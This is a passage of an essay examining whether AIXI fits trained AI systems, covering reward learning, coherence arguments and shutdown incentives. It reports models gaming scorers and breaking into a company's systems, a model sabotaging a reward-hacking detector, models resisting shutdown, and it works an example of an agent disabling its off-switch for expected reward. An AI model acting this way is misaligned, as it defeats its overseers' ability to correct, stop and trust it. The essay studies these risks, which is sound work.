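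In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tried to get much closer to Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with only seven instructions and trained networks to predict the output. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. They tried five kinds of network in three sizes and trained each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

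The larger networks generally predicted better. On the programs' output, all the networks had a lower loss than a loose limit calculated from the lengths of the programs, which the networks never saw. The team also trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees, the kind of model used in the Monte Carlo version of AIXI. The largest transformers (the type of network behind current language models) matched an exact method for predicting these sequences.

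Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, which suggests that they had learned something general. But they predicted poorly when the team tested them on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. LSTMs, an older type of network, did much better. The exact method for suffix trees works at any length, so the transformers had matched its predictions without learning an equally general procedure.

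Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that trainers can favour interesting programs without losing universality in the limit. In the programming language they used, this raised the yield of such programs 137-fold. They write that they cannot guarantee their networks are universal. Their work mainly supports the first reading of the convergence claim, because they chose the training data so that the ideal predictor would approach Solomonoff's.

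### Whether ordinary language models do the same

Internet text is not the output of random programs. Genewein and colleagues argue that it still comes from a very broad range of processes, so a large network that learns to predict it can count as a limited approximation of universal compression. (Prediction and compression are equivalent here, because a file takes fewer bits to store if a model predicts it well.)

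Chinchilla was trained on text but can also compress images and audio, which is evidence that trained systems resemble AIXI. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, it reduced image data to 48.0 per cent of their original size, against 61.7 per cent for PNG, and audio to 21.0 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes for each of its 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one. However, Genewein and colleagues think a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data, in which case the knowledge stored in the model is not added to the compressed size.

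Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved that the training of language models approximates the universal prior. Their proof turns a model's compressed texts into programs, which contribute some of the weight that the universal prior gives to each text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that this gives only a lower bound on the weight, and doesn't show that the programs left out contribute little. This objection seems right, because an ordinary zip program would also provide a lower bound, and zip isn't regarded as an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

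Zenil and colleagues also report a test of 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Each model predicted streams of digits from a known class of 177,591 programs and was compared with a simple code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a starting weight of 0.10 can never be more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. Every model exceeded this limit. After 24 digits, the best was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others fell steadily further behind.

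The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight given to the simple code. A mixture that gave it a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192 could settle 7 to 13 bits behind, as the three best models did, so those models might still be mixtures of some sort. The models that kept falling further behind are better evidence for Zenil and colleagues, because no mixture that includes the simple code can do so indefinitely. But the models had learned from text, where bare streams of digits are rare, and most of today's leading systems are probably much larger than 35 billion parameters.

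A small experiment with GPT-2, an early series of language models, gave a more favourable result. A researcher gave the models 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs. The models predicted these sequences far better than simple statistical models did, and almost as well as a transformer trained on such sequences. If scale brought the GPT-2 models closer to Solomonoff induction, the larger ones should have predicted better than the smaller ones, but they did not do so consistently.

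Another test uses a rule that every Bayesian predictor must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. The current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts the predictor expects to make after the next observation. In the example with two coins, the forecast is 0.5 before any toss, then 0.82 after a head or 0.18 after a tail, which average to 0.5. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that another team found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. The review's response is that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves open how closely real networks follow it.

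Training often penalises large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, with the right penalty strength and as tasks become endlessly complex, the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses its data almost as well as the best choice under a prior that favours short programs. This theorem is also about the best possible network, which ordinary training may not find.

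### Good on average, bad in rare cases

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the theory still holds when a predictor is only almost optimal. Suppose a binary source always starts its output with a particular string, and the ideal mixture gives both the source and the string a probability of about one in a million. A flawed predictor matches the ideal one except after this string, when it gives 0 and 1 equal chances for the next 10,000 digits. Each of these predictions adds at most 1 bit to the loss, and the string appears in only one sequence in a million. The average loss per sequence therefore rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, which a developer would hardly notice.

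On the rare source itself, the flawed predictor guesses blindly 10,000 times. If the source is deterministic, each guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5,000. The ideal predictor's total would be at most about 14.

Li and Teng prove that, in general, an excess loss of η can cause an extra error of about η/*w* in an environment of weight *w*, but that the average extra error is only about η if environments are as common in use as in training. If some environments are up to *C* times as common in use as in training, the upper bound on this average grows with *C*. Li and Teng recommend adding training data for tasks that are important but rare.

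Theorems about Solomonoff induction may not apply to a trained model, because the original guarantee covers every computable environment, while the approximate version is useful only for common ones. Many safety arguments are about rare situations, such as the first time a system has a real chance to escape its operators' control. Li and Teng show that a predictor with such a flaw can exist, but they don't show that training tends to produce one.

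Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical case for taking current methods all the way to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive". They say today's models are weak at learning continually, handling very long texts and planning reliably. They also acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main influence on modern AI.

### Planning without a visible search

AIXI plans by comparing possible futures. Reinforcement learning on a network works differently. In its simplest form, the network takes an action, gets a reward, and has its weights *θ* (theta) changed by

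$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the network gave to action *a* after history *h*, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. The reward *r* and a small constant α (alpha) determine the size of the step. A reward of 2 strengthens the action twice as much as a reward of 1, and a negative reward weakens it. The reward *r* is for something the network has already done, whereas the rewards in AIXI's formula are ones the agent might get in the future.

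Meulemans and colleagues describe this sort of learning as retrospective. Developers usually use the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy, whereas AIXI would use its predictions to choose actions. Suppose door A gave a reward of 10 throughout training and door B gave 1, and a reliable notice then says that the rewards have been swapped. AIXI would believe the notice and choose B. A trained policy might keep choosing A until new rewards changed its weights, unless its training had taught it to act on notices.

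Cole Wyeth concedes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that reinforcement learning produces a policy with no explicit planning to inspect. He thinks the AIXI perspective may therefore overestimate how much access researchers have to a system's workings. An engineer could read AIXI's predictions and its goal separately, and replace one without changing the other, but a trained network may mix them.

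A network may be able to plan even when no search is visible. A DeepMind team trained a transformer on 10 million chess games, with each position labelled by the strong chess program Stockfish. The network learned to estimate how good a position was and played well without searching through moves, even in positions it had never seen. Even with 270 million parameters, it remained weaker than Stockfish. Researchers who examined another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, found that some of its internal layers represented future positions, so it seems to look ahead.

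AIXI's own theory also weakens the contrast. Self-AIXI, the variant that predicts its own behaviour, shows that a good enough predictor can largely replace search. Genewein and colleagues suggest adding explicit planning to a general predictor, but say it is an open question how far today's AI agents already combine the two, or learn to do so without being designed for it.

### What reward does to a network

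Even a system that predicts and plans like AIXI might pursue something other than reward. Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems with colleagues, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people wrongly assume a system trained with reward must pursue reward. In the weight-change formula above, reward only controls how much training strengthens an action, so a network can learn from reward without representing it.

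Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button changes its weights. But if it cares about rubbish, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons. The outcome would be different if the robot had stumbled on the button early in training and collected reward for pressing it.

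Robots with different goals could behave identically throughout training:

| What the robot learned to pursue | During training | If it could press the button | If it knew that rewards had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Bins the rubbish | Presses it | Has no reason to continue |
| A clean floor | Bins the rubbish | Ignores it | Continues until the floor is clean |
| Carrying loose objects to bins | Bins the rubbish | Puts the button in a bin, if it is loose | Continues as long as there are loose objects |

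A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, who otherwise admires the model, objects that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", meaning the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. AIXI by definition pursues the goal that a researcher writes into its formula, so the formula cannot show how training might produce a different goal.

### The replies to the inner-alignment objection

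Wyeth agreed that this seemed to be a major obstacle, but offered a partial equivalent within AIXI. AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, and a bad prior could make it hold on to a wildly wrong theory about them. It would still be maximising expected reward, but its behaviour might look as though it had learned the wrong goal. This covers some of the same behaviour but has a different cause, because AIXI would have a false belief about reward, while the robot that wants a clean floor need not be mistaken about anything.

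Wyeth's main reply was that today's models don't receive rewards while they work, but companies want to run them on longer tasks and keep training them as they go. A capable system could then probably tell how well it was doing from the updates to its weights, and developers might simply show it the rewards. The DeepMind review gives the Adaptive Agent as an example of a network that does use rewards while it works. It was trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world and can work out a new task from the reward signal alone within a handful of attempts.

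The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement expects companies to move in this direction more slowly. Companies now combine training on text with rewards for separate tasks, partly because people can judge one task more easily than a whole career. The commenter thinks any longer-term method will have to solve the same problem of communicating what people want.

Wyeth described three ways in which a system might stop pursuing reward, or turn out never to have pursued it:

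- Its behaviour no longer makes sense once training ends and the rewards stop.
- It becomes much more intelligent, reflects on itself, and ceases to care about reward.
- It always preferred some substitute that happened to coincide with reward, until circumstances changed.

Discussions with Michael Cohen had made Wyeth less worried about the last two. Training rewards a system for pursuing reward, and almost nothing else, over a huge variety of tasks. People worry about neural networks because they apply what they learn so successfully to new situations, and Wyeth expects a network that does this well enough to end up behaving something like AIXI. He asked why a change of date that could suddenly alter a system's goals wouldn't also ruin its abilities. He admitted he was confused about the question, and did not want anyone to proceed as if there were no problem.

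This argument gives too little weight to the difference between goals and abilities. Training corrects a robot that is bad at finding bins, because the robot loses reward whatever its goal is. But it doesn't correct a robot that wants a clean floor as long as the trainer rewards clean floors, because that robot already gets full reward. When circumstances change, its skill at finding bins is still just as useful to it. Li and Teng's theorem is about prediction, not goals, but it adds a reason for doubt, because a system can do extremely well on average and still behave very differently after a rare trigger such as an unusual date.

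Cohen replied that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment in the AIXI framework. He doesn't consider it a likely problem for highly advanced agents, but thinks the framework can accommodate it. Even if he is right about the history, AIXI's formula cannot predict which goal a particular course of training will produce.

### What models do when they can cheat

Reward hacking, meaning getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, does not settle whether trained models seek reward. A model could also cheat out of a habit it picked up in training, or because it misunderstood the task.

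METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, described many cases of models cheating on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of research tasks. When told to make a program faster, for example, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. On a larger set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see how the first set was scored. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this behaviour, it answered no every time, so it probably had not misunderstood the task. This suggests that o3 was pursuing a score rather than the user's aims, but it doesn't show whether o3 had a general desire for reward or a learned habit of exploiting any scoring program within reach.

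In June 2026, METR also reported cheating by a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider its measurements of that model's abilities robust. This suggests that cheating has persisted across several generations of models. That persistence alone does not favour either explanation, because models that seek reward and models that cheat out of habit would both keep cheating.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A system that pursues scores would be expected to take an interest in the scorer. But this was a test, not a training run, so a high score would not normally have brought the agents any reward in the sense of the weight-change formula.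 The finding therefore fits a learned concern with scores better than AIXI, though a system that could not tell tests from training might behave the same way.

Experiments in which researchers deliberately teach models to cheat are more informative. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models including GPT-4.1 on about 1,000 examples of harmless cheating, such as filling a poem with the words a grader was looking for. The models then cheated on new kinds of task. They preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave them the highest reward. Although this behaviour resembles reward-seeking, the models were trained to imitate examples and received no rewards, so they picked up an interest in reward as they might have picked up a writing style. GPT-4.1 also began to give harmful advice and resist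 being shut down, neither of which was in the examples. The experiment supports the view that trained models pursue a learned proxy, which in this case included reward.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became deceptive and uncooperative in unrelated situations. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time. The sabotage earned no reward in that test, though an agent planning for later rewards might have had a reason to weaken the detector.

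The team then repeated the training with a line in the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. An agent that cared only about reward would have had little reason to respond to the new line, because the same cheating earned the same rewards. What the model learned depended not only on the rewards but also, to a large extent, on the explanation that came with them. This is the clearest evidence here that the model learned a proxy and does not closely resemble AIXI.

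## What evidence should ground the choice of a model

Anthropic's model existed, so researchers could test whether it was pursuing reward. Many claims drawn from AIXI are about systems that nobody has built, so anyone making them needs another reason to think AIXI fits those systems. The most ambitious reason is that any sufficiently capable agent must maximise expected utility, no matter who builds it or how. If that were true, researchers could predict a good deal about future AI before observing it.

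### The coherence argument

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a carrot and a carrot to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with an apple, pays for a carrot, then for a banana, then for an apple. It now has what it started with and is three pence poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

The coherence argument extends this example to every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences obey four axioms:

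| Axiom | What it requires | How an agent that breaks it might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. | It swaps an option for one it can't rank against it, then swaps that for a worse version of the original. |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. | It pays to trade in a circle. |
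| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead. | It pays to swap A for B before a gamble is over, and pays to swap back afterwards. |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for A at a small enough risk of C. | It pays a fixed price to avoid a risk, however tiny the risk is. |

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument in three premises. The first is that agents that break the axioms can be exploited through trades that guarantee them a loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because its developers will work hard to make it competent. The third is that knowing an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three premises, though he thinks weaker versions of the argument are worth developing.

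Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, which leaves a gap in the last row of the table. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but the agent isn't certain to lose. Bales can imagine an advanced AI behaving this way, for example if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

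Even a successful argument would only support modelling future AI as some kind of expected-utility maximiser, not as AIXI in particular. The axioms don't require AIXI's universal prior, or a utility that the agent receives as a reward among its percepts.

### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that the conclusion rules out no behaviour. The agent that paid three pence for its own apple maximises utility perfectly if it values a carrot at noon, a banana at one o'clock and an apple at two. A robot that twitches forever maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that series of twitches and 0 to everything else. So even if every capable agent maximises expected utility, it doesn't follow that capable agents gather resources or resist interference. Shah allows that there may be other reasons to expect AI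 to pursue goals.

Bales agrees, and concludes that the argument is informative only if we restrict the utility functions an AI might have. A researcher could do this by studying today's systems and assuming that later ones will be developed from them, or by arguing that simple utility functions are more likely. Either way, the researcher needs to know something about actual AI, although the argument was meant to work without such knowledge.

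Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written for the research group AI Impacts, replied that Shah was asking for logical proof when the question is about probability. An argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. It also matters which preferences an agent actually has. If an AI wants to make paperclips but keeps wasting wire on circular trades, the AI or its developers have a reason to correct the trades, and the corrected AI will pursue paperclips more effectively. There is no need to explain the trades by supposing that the AI valued each one at a particular hour.

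Grace is right that a pressure towards coherence would be evidence. But the strength of that pressure depends on how often an AI loses anything by being inconsistent, and Bales gives reasons to think the losses are often small. A company board that votes by majority can prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because a different majority forms on each vote, yet such boards survive fierce competition. A money pump also needs someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade, whereas real swindlers usually just lie. Developers who want to protect an AI from losses might do better to teach it about fraud or the stock market than to make its preferences more consistent, and full consistency would take a great deal of computation. Bales therefore expects exploitation to push AI towards expected-utility maximisation only to some extent, and mostly in situations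 the AI often meets.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

Thornley (2023) makes a more basic complaint in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. For about fifteen years, people in AI safety had written that theorems prove the link between exploitation and failing to maximise expected utility. Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and found that none of them does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show how a bookmaker can exploit someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does connect wasteful policies with failing to maximise expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

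Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent isn't indifferent, because if it valued the two equally, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. It might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

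Thornley and Shah argued about this in the post's comments. Shah offered a short theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between situations: if nobody can pump money from it, its preferences aren't cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and Shah had already acknowledged that an agent with a price for everything has complete preferences by assumption. They agreed on the mathematics but not on whether anybody had made a serious error. Another commenter compared Thornley's post to denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist because they have assumptions. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

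Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, since he only wants to model how an AI behaves. This seems too generous to the argument if an AI can follow Thornley's rule, because its behaviour then depends on which options it has turned down, and a modeller who assumed complete preferences would miss this.

The critic in the 2015 exchange wanted researchers to relax von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for two reasons, and Thornley's example illustrates both. Actual minds often can't rank an egg against an album, and people may want an AI with similar gaps in its preferences. When researchers at MIRI looked for an agent that would let its operators switch it off, they considered only agents with complete preferences. Such an agent will often prefer either that somebody presses the button or that nobody does, which gives it a reason to interfere. Thornley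 hopes that an agent with no preference between a shorter life and a longer one would not give anything up to influence the button. If he is right, assuming completeness made the shutdown problem look harder than it is.

### How coherent today's models are

Researchers can measure coherence in existing systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. They then included lotteries among the options. An expected-utility maximiser that gives one outcome a utility of 10 and another a utility of 0 should give an even chance of either a utility of 5. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models got larger, and the team concluded that larger models look more like expected-utility maximisers.

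Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should not prefer it less often when the outcome improves. The table gives the share of comparisons in which three sizes of GPT-5.4 never slipped backwards on the way up:

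| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Other language models also wrote and checked the order of the versions, with corrections from human reviewers, so a model with unusual values could fail even if those values were consistent. Still, the results make it hard to claim that coherence simply grows with capability.

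*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the mistakes models make. A model that makes the same mistake every time looks like a system pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time looks merely unreliable. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, inconsistent mistakes made up a larger share of the error. This doesn't contradict Ajayi and colleagues, who compared the same models with reasoning on and off. The questions that make a model reason for longest are probably the hard ones, and their difficulty may explain the inconsistency. Together, the studies suggest that the coherence argument does not yet describe even the best-known systems well, but they can't show whether it will describe much more capable ones.

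### Building models from evidence about minds

The critic's alternative was to start from real evidence and build upwards. A comment under Gooen and Shovelain's post gives a possible example. The commenter was impressed by how well "resource-rational" models of thought explain facts about real minds that unbounded models either can't explain or dismiss as irrational. A resource-rational agent makes the best use of limited time and computing power, so it stops thinking when further thought isn't worth the resources. Suppose one jar of jam is worth 20p more to a shopper than another, but finding out which would take a minute that the shopper values at 50p. Someone who judges the shopper by an unbounded model will call grabbing the nearest jar a mistake whenever it turns out to be the worse one. Under a resource-rational model, grabbing it is the right choice because the minute saved is worth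 more than the 20p at stake.

The same applies to beliefs. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide whether a puzzle will have a solution, then hands the puzzle to a person who is too slow to solve it. This person can reasonably be 50 per cent confident that a solution exists, but an agent with unlimited computing power would know whether one does.

Jessicat, who defended unbounded analysis in the same discussion, was also using a model of limited agents. It gives each action *a* a probability

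$$P(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]}$$

where *p*(*a*) is how likely the agent is to take the action out of habit, E[*U* | *a*] is the action's expected utility, and α measures how rational the agent is. Take two actions with equal habits and expected utilities of 1 and 0. With α at 0, the agent picks the better one half the time. With α at 1 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and with α at 5 more than 99 per cent. As α grows without limit, the agent becomes an exact maximiser, like AIXI. A researcher can therefore start with a limited agent, fit α to observed behaviour, and see which conclusions change on the way to the limit.

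Evidence about minds counts against treating AIXI as a description of intelligence in general. Bales cites evidence that people break the axioms of expected utility in various ways, while many other animals roughly obey them. More intelligence seems to bring more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* also draws on evolved minds, and proposes that intelligent systems mostly run whatever computations served them well in the past instead of maximising a fixed goal.

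One objection to relying on evidence is that nobody can observe a system that doesn't exist. Humans are a single species shaped by evolution, and today's language models may have little in common with their successors. Forecasts from evidence also go wrong. The LessWrong commenter who forecast a patchwork of techniques had appealed to neuroscience and experience with AI, and that forecast held up only in part. In the announcement of AIXI Labs, Wyeth concedes that his earlier view of what language models could not do has mostly failed to predict events.

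Bottom-up modelling must therefore assume that the target system will resemble, in some stated respect, systems already observed. That assumption is safer for next year's models than for a superintelligence. But it is easier to check than the premise that all capable agents are coherent, because researchers can test it on each new generation of models.

### What engineers can see and change

A modeller who can't establish what future AI will be like might still ask which model matches the controls that engineers have. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, published in March 2026, Wyeth compares several research programmes by "access level", meaning how much of an agent's workings each one assumes that people can read or alter. His doubts about AIXI's rivals are more specific than the usual complaint that they are unrealistic:

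| Approach | What it models | Wyeth's concern |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | An agent that learns to predict its percepts from all computable hypotheses and plans to maximise reward | Trained systems may not keep prediction and planning apart |
| Causal incentive models | The causes and effects that link an agent's decisions to its goal, drawn as a diagram | Researchers may slip into assuming that the agent represents the world by the same diagram |
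| Assistance games | A person and an AI with a shared payoff that depends on preferences only the person knows | Nobody has defined the preferences of a person, or a computer terminal, that is just one part of the physical world |
| Debate | A contest in which strong AI systems argue and a weaker judge has to find the truth | It assumes that training fully achieves the incentives, and does not address systems that learn the wrong goal |
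| Singular learning theory | How the many parameter settings that fit the data equally well affect what a network learns | It may be too detailed to show which behaviour people should select |

Wyeth thinks AIXI sits at a useful level between these. Training on text prediction produces something close to a black box that outputs probabilities, and developers then train it with rewards, so engineers have rough counterparts to AIXI's predictions and its goal. He also argues that self-improvement currently looks more like faster software engineering than like a program rewriting itself, so it matters less that AIXI doesn't cover it. He wants safety researchers to plan for kinds of access they might plausibly get, such as a separate predictive model, or training that makes a system optimise only for near-term outcomes. He would not plan on finding a cleanly separated representation of human values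 inside a network.

This is a good reason to study AIXI, but it supports a narrower claim than Wyeth sometimes makes. A model can have the same controls as a real system and still predict the wrong behaviour when someone adjusts them. The controls also change, since reinforcement learning after training on text prediction can hide the probabilities that made the comparison attractive. Wyeth warns that his career gives him an incentive to favour AIXI, and he offers the list as an illustration, without measuring how well each approach fits.

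The comparison also suggests that different people need different models. An engineer who chooses training data has more use for a theory of learning, and one who designs how an AI asks its users questions has more use for an assistance game. Bales likewise recommends using several models, including game theory for AI systems that deal with each other and with people. The drawback is that people with several models can pick whichever one supports their view, unless they have said beforehand what each is for.

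### Funders and track records

People who can't settle such questions in theory often ask what a line of research has produced. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had experts review MIRI's theoretical work. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also thought, with much uncertainty, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000. In an assessment published in 2017, Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, doubted that MIRI's theory of reliable agents would do much to make advanced AI safe. He thought it more promising to have AI learn from people how to reason. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction.

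In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private. It later reported disappointing progress on its newer projects, and by 2024 it had moved most of its effort to informing the public and policymakers. Little of MIRI's research had been about AIXI itself. In early 2025, Wyeth reported that nothing in a survey of the previous year's safety research seemed to extend AIXI's theory or even use its tools.

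AIXI Labs started in 2026 with grants from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from a fund called AISTOF. Wyeth has separate funding from "CG", presumably Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The group says its approach is not very different from MIRI's old one, except that it is more willing to publish.

This history is weak evidence for or against AIXI. Reviewers could judge whether a paper was clever, but nobody could check whether it had made an advanced AI safer. One expert's opinion of one paper helped to change a funder's mind within about a year. MIRI changed direction partly because it believed no technical research would be ready in time, a reason that would also count against AIXI's competitors. A theory that few people have worked on will have produced few results whether or not it is good. Shannon's chess procedure would also have looked unproductive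 for decades.

Success stories have similar problems. Wyeth points out that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recommended the theory behind Solomonoff induction for understanding how neural networks generalise. He also conjectures that machine-learning researchers who like AIXI often become very successful. But enthusiasts who achieved little are harder to notice, and the successful ones made AI more capable, which is different from making it safe.

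It can even be a cost. Gooen and Shovelain tried to calculate how much. Suppose the world needs ten times as much friendliness research as general research, the rest of the world produces *G* units of general research a year and almost no friendliness research, and a safety project leaks λ units of general research for every unit of friendliness research. To finish in time, the project has to produce each year

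$$F=\frac{10\,G}{1-10\lambda}$$

With no leakage, it needs ten times the rest of the world's output. With λ at 0.05 it needs twenty times, and at 0.1 no amount is enough. Nobody knows how to measure these units, as commenters complained, so the formula can't be used to judge AIXI. It does show why a model's record of useful by-products isn't necessarily a reason to choose it. When a commenter asked whether AIXI Labs might advance dangerous capabilities, someone conceded in reply that the concern was "not entirely unfounded" but argued that engineers usually build new capabilities before theorists explain them. The group also says it would argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

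### A test for modellers

None of these grounds is strong enough to choose a model once and for all, but a modeller can still make a particular claim precise enough to check. That takes four steps:

1. Name the real system that the claim is about.
2. List the assumptions of the model that are false of that system.
3. Work out which conclusions survive when each assumption is relaxed.
4. State what observation would count against the model.

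One example is the claim that AIXI-like agents resist shutdown. "AI" is too vague a target for this claim, so we consider a language-model agent that knows how its operators would switch it off. A company runs the agent for weeks on one task and keeps training it on the rewards it receives.

Suppose the agent in the model receives a reward of 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. There is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off halfway, after which it receives nothing. It would then lose 300, so its expected loss is 60. If disabling the switch is certain to work and reduces its total reward by 5, AIXI disables the switch and gains 55 in expectation.

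The model's false assumptions do not all matter equally:

| False assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The agent maximises exactly. | The conclusion survives if the gain is large compared with the agent's errors and its habits don't prevent it. |
| It starts from a universal prior. | The conclusion survives if training has taught the agent what the switch does and how to disable it. |
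| It is separate from the world. | The conclusion may get stronger, since language models can describe their own shutdown and AIXI has trouble representing its own. |
| It maximises total future reward. | The conclusion survives for other long-term goals that shutdown would hinder, but not for an agent that cares only about the next step. |
| It can rank all outcomes. | The conclusion fails if the agent has no preference between running for longer and stopping sooner. |

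Jessicat's formula makes the claim in the first row more precise. If α is only 0.1 and the agent's habits favour neither disabling the switch nor leaving it alone, a gain of 55 makes it disable the switch more than 99 per cent of the time. If training has made disabling the switch a million times less habitual, the probability drops to about 1 in 4,000. But with α at 1, the agent almost always disables the switch despite that training. The claim therefore depends on whether capability raises α faster than safety training weakens the habit, which can't be determined from AIXI's formula because it has no term for habits.

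A narrower claim still holds. An agent will tend to resist shutdown if it pursues something over a long period, expects to lose much of it if shut down, knows an easy way to prevent shutdown, and has no strong habit or other goal that stops it. Bales describes a similar case, in which an AI that values every chess game it wins, with no upper limit, has a reason to survive and gather resources. The power-seeking theorems don't establish how many real systems meet these conditions.

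The last step is to say what would count against the model. If expected reward drives the resistance, the agent should resist less as its task nears the end, and stop resisting if the operators give it more reward for accepting shutdown than it would otherwise get. If it resists just as often with one step left as with a thousand, or if rewording the instructions stops it while the rewards stay the same, AIXI would be the wrong explanation. Resistance alone doesn't confirm the model, since GPT-4.1 came to resist shutdown without receiving any rewards. It should also count against the claim if agents that meet all the conditions keep leaving the switch alone. Before running the tests, the modeller has to say how many such cases would be enough, because a defender can otherwise always reply that the agents were waiting for a better opportunity.
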